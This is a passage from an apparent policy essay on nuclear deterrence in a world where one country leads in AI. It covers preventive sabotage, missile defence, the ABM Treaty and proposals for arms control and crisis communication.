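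Nuclear weapons make this choice much less attractive. If a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the leader will one day disarm it, starting a nuclear war now would swap a possible disaster for an almost certain one. Governments have attacked nuclear programmes preventively, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but the countries they attacked could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Sabotage is more likely. Pimpale lists several options for a lagging country, including disrupting the leader's supply chain, corrupting the data its AI learns from and interfering with training runs. He thinks direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. He also argues that sabotage works only before the leader has trained AI capable of doing the research. A rival would therefore have to act early, when it knew least about whether the danger was real. If the leader traced the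 sabotage, it might speed up its defences, leaving the rival even less time.

### Defences on both sides, or limited by treaty

Supporters of missile defence have long argued that it can make a first strike less likely. The Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* proposed a transition in stages over several decades, with early defences for missile silos. A Soviet planner who could no longer count on destroying the silos would have less reason to attack. The last row of the index table supports this, since defending A's missiles raises the index from 0.64 to 0.77, while defending its cities lowers it to 0.34. A country that wanted to reassure its rival could defend its missile bases first, but this would save far fewer people than defending its cities.

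The Heritage Foundation's *A Timetable for Deploying A Strategic Defense* saw a real possibility that Moscow would agree to move towards defences together with the United States. President Reagan had tried to make this easier by offering to share the technology. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Mikhail Gorbachev told him he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union milking machines. The talks broke down over Gorbachev's demand that the United States confine its research on space defences to the laboratory for ten years.

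An AI leader would have even more trouble making such an offer believable. Sharing an interceptor's design would help the rival learn how to defeat it, and sharing the AI that designed it would give away the lead. The leader could build defences for its rival and keep the software, but the rival would then depend on equipment that the leader might be able to switch off.

Limits on defences have a better record. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site each. The treaty lasted 30 years. Both countries added thousands of warheads in its first decade and a half, but it was still in force when they agreed to their first deep cuts in 1991. Its limits were fairly easy to check. American satellites spotted a large radar that the Soviet Union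 was building at a forbidden site in Siberia, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and tore the radar down.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build the small defence it now has against North Korea. In 2018 Putin presented the Burevestnik and Poseidon as Russia's response to American missile defences. Geist and Lohn see Poseidon as a sign of how much Russian leaders worry that these defences and precise American weapons could undermine their deterrent. The 44 American interceptors could have stopped very little of a Russian attack, so Russia was responding to what the system might become.

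The same fear would make it harder to write a new treaty covering an AI leader. A limit of 100 interceptors is useful when the next 100 would take years to build. If the leader could double its factories' output and its stock of interceptors every three months, it could go from 100 to 1,600 in a year. The treaty would have to restrict rocket launches or factories as well, and it would still not cover improvements in software.

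Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign anyway, because only the lagging country would gain. But the leader would also gain if its rival's missiles were kept off hair-trigger alert, since a false alarm in Beijing or Moscow could prompt a launch that destroys American cities. The leader might at least accept measures that leave its defences alone. Horowitz suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning, and a forum for discussing accidents with autonomous military systems, modelled on one the superpowers used for incidents at sea. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but La Nouvelle Tribune reports that no official talks have followed. Even modest arrangements can fail over details. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where their officers would share data on missile launches,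 but the governments argued over taxes and legal liability, and it never opened.
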